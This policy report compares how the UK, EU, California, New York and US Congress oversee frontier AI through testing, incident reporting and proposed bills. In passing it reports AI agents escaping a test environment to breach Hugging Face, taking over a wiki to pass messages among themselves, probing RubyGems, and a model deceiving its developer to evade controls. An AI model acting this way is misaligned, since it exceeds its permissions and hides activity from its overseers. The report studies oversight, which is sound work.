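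The institute has published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. It built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The test therefore showed that the model could carry out a long attack alone, but not that it could succeed against a well-defended company.

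The institute needed Anthropic's consent to run this test on such a restricted model. It had no legal power to obtain Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic withheld the model in September after the White House's request. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. If the institute asks for powers to compel developers, they may share less with it before a law passes.

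### No British bill yet

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years after it took office, there is no sign of a government bill to do this.

On October 12, 2026, the government announced a package of security measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It includes changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. It did not satisfy the House of Commons committee that oversees the business department. In *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published five weeks later, the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.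 It identified ten gaps, including the lack of:

- statutory powers to get access to models
- mandatory incident reporting
- a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment

The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. It suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Ministers normally answer a committee's report within two months, so a reply is due around mid-January 2027.

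No British AI law required OpenAI to tell the institute about the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI's agents had taken British users' personal data, data-protection law might have required a report within 72 hours, but that duty would have fallen mainly on Hugging Face, which held the data.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its strictest rules for developers to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

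Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. Developers must also protect the model and its hardware from intruders. They must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that enforces these rules.

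The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The amendment did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

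Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to:

- request documents and information from a developer
- evaluate a model and demand access to it, if the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk
- require a developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

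For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the highest fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or giving misleading information. If Larkfield sold a model in Europe, it could not refuse every official tester access, as it could in the United States.

These powers are weaker before a release. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before they are released. But the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, so a developer would have a good argument for refusing such an evaluation. The Act also doesn't require developers to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

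The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office can appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf, but it still has to choose its cases carefully.

### How the code of practice works

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with developers, researchers and others. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

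Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. A developer that signs can cite the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't must show the AI Office another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, whereas Microsoft could avoid the duties in September's White House accord by staying out of it.

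A developer that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale. It must normally bring in outside evaluators too. The chapter also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines that run from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
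| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If an intruder copied part of Larkfield's weights, Larkfield would probably have five days to report the theft. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the Commission's guidance, but this doesn't stop the Commission from investigating what the report describes.

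### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office has relied mainly on "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and planned to use formal powers only where those proved insufficient, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from the requests that the office now expects developers either to have signed the code or to be following its chapters in another way.

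In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The AI Office sent them because it was not satisfied with the documents the companies had volunteered, according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Britain's institute could have asked the same questions, but it could not have fined a company for refusing to answer.

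Both companies replied. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There is no public record of the Commission fining a developer under these rules or forcing one to open a model for testing.

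### Whether OpenAI had to report to Brussels

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but it is less clear that it had to. The exemption for research and testing excludes tests under real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) notes that nobody knows how this exclusion applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. OpenAI has also said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

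The other model in the test was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. This greatly strengthens the case for a duty to report. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, it could have argued more convincingly that the Act did not apply. The exemption could therefore cover unreleased models, which are the ones governments know least about.

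Another OpenAI incident shows how uncertain the reporting duty is in practice. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage, so the incident doesn't clearly fit any of the code's deadlines.

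Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* later said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Commission's on-the-record confirmation is better evidence. But the Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that it had received no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Security researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a flaw. OpenAI says the agents used it for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. If OpenAI is right, the incident may not have been serious enough to report, but the Commission can't easily judge that without a report from the company.

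### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

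All the developers the Act covers must report a "critical safety incident", a term that New York has adopted too. The reporting rules compare as follows:

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Reports go to | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
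| Deadline | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Reports are exempt from the state's public-records law | At least the state's general exemption for trade secrets |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

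The 24-hour warning in California goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, for example, only if the theft leads to death or injury. Larkfield would have to report its stolen weights to the European Union but not to California.

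The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach meets all these conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. It is even harder to show that a breach with limited damage and no injuries materially increased the risk of mass casualties.

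This gap results from the bargaining that got the law passed. A September analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists late changes that limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after the breach, Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called the narrower coverage a mistake.

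OpenAI agreed that the law needed strengthening and asked California in August to strengthen it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

Even if an incident were reportable, the state would learn little from the report. The Act requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Officials would not automatically learn how the sandbox failed or how long OpenAI took to notice. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to write more detailed reporting rules and to investigate after an incident.

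California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can already investigate companies under his general powers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that he opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed the company for more information about its models' security and risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance. Bonta's inquiry fits that prediction, since he opened it after the breach became public.

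### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. Its reporting duty does not begin until January 1, 2027, so OpenAI did not have to report to New York in July. Even if the duty had been in effect, OpenAI might not have had to report, because the amended act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident.

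New York differs mainly in its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, FoxxeLabs contrasts this deadline with the EU's rules and asks why the EU can't match it. The comparison is only partly fair, because the EU's code gives signatories just two days to report the worst infrastructure incidents. The code also covers thefts and break-ins that New York's law covers only if they cause serious harm, and a short deadline adds little if most incidents don't have to be reported.

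New York went further than California by creating a dedicated office for the law. The office's staff have not yet received any reports from developers, but they may eventually understand them better than emergency planners can.

### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it or that it is meant to replace. In 2025, Congress considered blocking most state AI laws through a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision.

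Trump tried again with an executive order that December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and consider withholding some broadband money from the states that had them. The order could not repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a president has no general power to cancel state laws. Neither Congress nor any court appears to have displaced either law by early December 2026.

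California's emergency office may designate a federal law or set of rules that is at least as strict as the state's on incident reports, and developers could then meet the state requirement by following the federal one. The SI Force's demand for reports would be a poor candidate because it sets no deadline and doesn't define an incident.

Other states have followed California, including Illinois, which has passed a law with the same definition of an incident. Any state that copies the definition unchanged will also copy its gaps. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) treats California's choices as a model for governments in the United States and abroad, and calls for California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

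### Whether the laws have produced more information

Whether consent or legal power yields more depends on the kind of information. Consent has produced more public information about what models can do. Britain's institute has published detailed test results, while the AI Office has published none from its power to evaluate models. The comparison favours Britain because its institute had nearly three years of practice before the AI Office could demand anything. It also leaves out anything the AI Office has learned in confidence from the reports that developers file under the code.

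The EU offers the strongest evidence that a legal duty gives governments more information about incidents than companies volunteer. OpenAI filed at least two reports with the AI Office, and both OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions that went beyond what they had volunteered. But the reports and answers are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much they added. OpenAI had also described the Hugging Face breach publicly. According to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

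Legal and voluntary disclosure are also hard to separate. A developer that expects questions from EU regulators may publish its own account first, which British officials can then read without using any legal power. EU law would be partly responsible for that disclosure, but nobody can say to what extent.

The known reports cover only a small part of what has happened. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour by frontier developers' products. Most were probably too minor for any law to require a report. Outside researchers brought the German wiki and RubyGems cases to light, which points to a more basic problem. A duty to report is of little use if the developer has not noticed the incident, and testing a model before its release would not necessarily reveal what its agents do months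 later. Better monitoring inside the company would help with both problems, but none of these reporting duties guarantees it.

No public figure exists for how many incidents developers have reported in California under SB 53, and New York has no reports to count yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. If the first summary contains few or no incidents, that may mean developers had little to report, or that the law's definition of an incident let them leave some out.

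## Whether cooperation should be put into a US statute

Congress has so far left frontier AI to voluntary agreements, presidential orders and laws written for other purposes. As of December 2026, three major bills before Congress would change this. A statute could do several different things, and a legislator can reasonably want some of them without the rest, but people often argue about such bills as if the only choice were between a statute and no statute.

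### Four things a statute could do

Congress could:

- establish an agency, by creating CAISI in law and giving it tasks and a budget
- protect information and cooperation, as the 2015 information-sharing law does when it shields companies from lawsuits
- require cooperation, for instance by making developers submit models for testing or report incidents
- let the government stop a release

Congress can establish an agency and protect shared information without requiring anything of developers that don't want to cooperate, so Larkfield could continue to refuse every test. A senator who believes that mandatory testing would cripple American companies could still vote to put CAISI into law, so that a new Commerce Secretary could not close it by memo. She could also vote to renew the 2015 law, so that a bank can warn others about a flaw without consulting its lawyers first.

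Established agencies often ask for more power, but Congress would have to vote again to grant it.

Requiring a test is also different from blocking a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint on OpenAI's website that would make CAISI's evaluation mandatory without letting CAISI block a release. Under such a law, Larkfield would have to hand over its model but could release it whatever the testers found. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's models off the market, although no law required the company to have them tested.

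### Proposals to put CAISI into law

The broadest proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released with four colleagues on June 4, 2026. It would have established CAISI by statute. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces that clause to an older bipartisan bill under which the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director.

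The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is roughly seven to ten times the center's current resources, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

Another clause would have extended the 2015 information-sharing law through fiscal year 2035, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A supporter of voluntary cooperation could have accepted these provisions, but the sponsors combined them with mandatory audits and a three-year override of state laws on AI development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

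Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft in July with a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has no section establishing CAISI. The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the office.

A narrower proposal from the House Science Committee (2026), dated June 22, would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. Another narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This year's defence authorisation bill does not appear to contain a clause establishing CAISI.

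### The three major bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two proposals from early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
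|---|---|---|---|
| Establish an agency | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Protect information | The July version let developers remove trade secrets from public reports | No provision reported | No provision reported |
| Require cooperation | Independent verifiers, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies, and binding standards |
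| Stop a release | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. That answers Bullock's objection to the June draft.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, letting CAISI limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

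Trahan has since revised the July version of the FRONTIER Act, but it shows in detail how a mandatory system could work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), duties grow with a developer's size:

- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations reports critical safety incidents and publishes a report on each new model.
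- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also publishes a safety framework and has an outside auditor check each year that it follows it.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier assesses the company's safety work continuously and can see unredacted records at any time.

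A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no accepted method exists for this. A model might speed up drug research and also slightly raise the chance of an epidemic. Two competent verifiers could disagree about either effect, and the developer chooses which of them to hire.

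Little time remains to pass the bills. The July bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Senate negotiators were then working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

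Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Republican support therefore matters, and Maloy is so far the only Republican supporting any of the three bills. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

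### The case for keeping cooperation voluntary

Officials can set up a voluntary arrangement faster than Congress can pass a law. Six companies promised in September to hire outside auditors, and the SI Force has since told developers to do so by December 31. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and companies apparently still had no duty to report under it in November 2026. But voluntary arrangements made quickly are also easy to abandon, and a developer that misses the December deadline faces no stated penalty. Congress could keep the voluntary system running while a statute takes effect.

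A stronger reason against a statute is that it could make companies less candid. Anthropic gave government testers unprotected models and a list of known weaknesses, though no law required it. A company that sees testers as future prosecutors may share only what the law requires. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the June draft's audits and data-sharing duties. The July bill would give companies some reason to hold back, because state attorneys general could receive incident reports and also sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Larkfield's lawyers would edit every report with those penalties in mind.

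However, the candour argument is limited because developers choose what to disclose, and a company has the most reason to disclose less when it has found something alarming.

People who can test frontier models are also scarce, and many of them work for developers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that funding CAISI to run the tests would not be enough "because the tests don't exist yet". It calls for the government to license private verifiers who would compete to invent the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity.

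Scarcity justifies building that capacity before imposing a deadline, but it is a weak reason to leave testing optional. The institute also points out that a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It counts only about five frontier labs, so $100 million a year would pay for a lot of testing at each one.

Competition with China strengthens the White House's objection that oversight would harm innovation. Delaying every American model by a month could help Chinese developers catch up, particularly if an understaffed office let license applications pile up under the MONITOR Act.

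But voluntary cooperation did not prevent delay in June, when Anthropic's models were unavailable for 18 days. Competition is also a reason for some requirements, because a Chinese company would gain far more from stealing an American model's weights than from a month's delay to an American rival. The July FRONTIER Act, unlike the September accord, would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for protecting their models' weights.

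Finally, Congress might lock bad tests into law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". California's definition of an incident, for example, probably did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

Congress can avoid much of this by leaving the technical details to an agency. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the July bill on this point. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier loses its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. But even this bill includes a rigid rule. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, so if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing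 power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### The case for a statute

Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) that legislation was needed to make independent monitors "a requirement of all companies". Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups made the same point in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Jacobs said that no industry "gets to police itself" and that AI should not be an exception (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

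Their argument is right about unwilling developers, because no voluntary system can cover them. How many of them a statute would cover depends on its thresholds. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue would need a verifier, so a start-up with a highly capable model and $2 billion in revenue would not. Congress also could not easily control a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights.

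A statute would also be harder for a new president to undo. Biden's AI order and Homeland Security's AI board ended in January 2025, while the advisory committee that Congress created still has a legal basis. But a statute does not guarantee a working program. The 2015 information-sharing law has repeatedly expired, and an administration that dislikes an agency can leave its posts empty or ask Congress for less money. Permanent authority and a steady budget matter more than simply having a statute.

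Of a statute's benefits, supporters are most likely to overestimate independence. The June draft would not have kept in office the CAISI director whom the White House removed in April, because an official who appoints a director can normally also dismiss him. Congress could try to restrict the director's removal, but the courts might not uphold the restriction after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Congress could do more for independence by deciding who sees the findings. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish redacted audit reports and send them to the US Attorney General and to any state attorney general who asked. It would also require the Commerce Secretary to send Congress every emergency order. Findings are much harder to suppress once many people in several governments have read them. Congress could likewise order CAISI to publish its evaluations with classified details removed.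 The White House could not then lawfully stop publication as it did in June.

It also matters who does the testing, because a verifier that depends on developers' fees may be lenient with them, as auditors have sometimes been with their clients. Government evaluators inside companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would avoid that problem but would answer to the administration. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federally funded research centers falls between these two options and could start without a new law.

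The case for a statute to protect companies that share information is very strong, because only Congress can block customers' lawsuits or add an exemption to the Freedom of Information Act. Yet none of the three major bills is known to offer much of this protection, and the clause that would have kept the 2015 law in force until 2035 was in a draft that its sponsors have abandoned. Even with that extension, the law would not have covered a report that a model had learned to write exploits unless Congress also widened the definition of a threat indicator.

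A statute can also limit the government. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls the present system "ad hoc governance" in which the White House decides on releases through orders and export controls. The July FRONTIER Act would replace some of this with a procedure. A provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to include the reasons for it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

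If the July bill had been law in June, Anthropic would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the problem, instead of 90 minutes to comply. Commerce might not have been able to issue the order, because it would have had to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A demonstration that Fable could exploit a software flaw probably doesn't meet that standard.

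The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to avoid this limit by citing another reason, such as the danger that Chinese intelligence would get the model, one of Commerce's grounds in June. Congress would have to say clearly whether export controls remain available.

Statutory limits on the government can also go too far. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. A developer has an interest in a statute that protects it from sudden orders and requires little of it in return.

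### What aviation does

American aviation has combined voluntary reporting with mandatory certification for about fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

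The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences for the mistakes they described. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who made an honest mistake and reported it to NASA within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have since filed about two million reports.

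This history supports part of the case for voluntary cooperation. People were more candid once the body collecting reports was separate from the one imposing penalties, and NASA and the FAA arranged this by agreement without waiting for Congress. But the waiver attracts pilots because the FAA can penalize them. An AI developer that faces no penalty for hiding a near-miss gains little from a promise of leniency. Congress strengthened voluntary reporting in 1996 by letting the FAA keep confidential the safety information that companies volunteer.

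Aircraft manufacturers must have their designs certified. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has approved the design, and approval can take five to nine years. The FAA can also ground aircraft already in service.

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that these powers are not enough without independent expertise. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and company pilots misled the agency about a flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the United States grounded the plane only after many other countries had. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over manufacturers' employees who do certification work and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. An AI law that relied on verifiers chosen by developers, or on a center too small to check their work, could fail in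 a similar way.

AI developers differ from airlines in ways that affect both reporting and certification. There are only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide who sent it, and developers would have to rely more on legal protection. New models also appear every few months, so a certification process that took years would make each one obsolete before release. Congress would do better to copy aviation's division of labour but set a shorter timetable.

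For Larkfield, that could mean a duty to tell a regulator within days if someone stole its weights or its model broke into a hospital's computers. Larkfield could also choose to report near-misses, such as an agent trying to leave a test environment and being stopped by the controls, to a neutral body with no power to punish it. The law would bar regulators from using those reports against the company. NIST is already building expertise on such near-misses, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also imposes export controls, and all three bills would put the new regulator there too.
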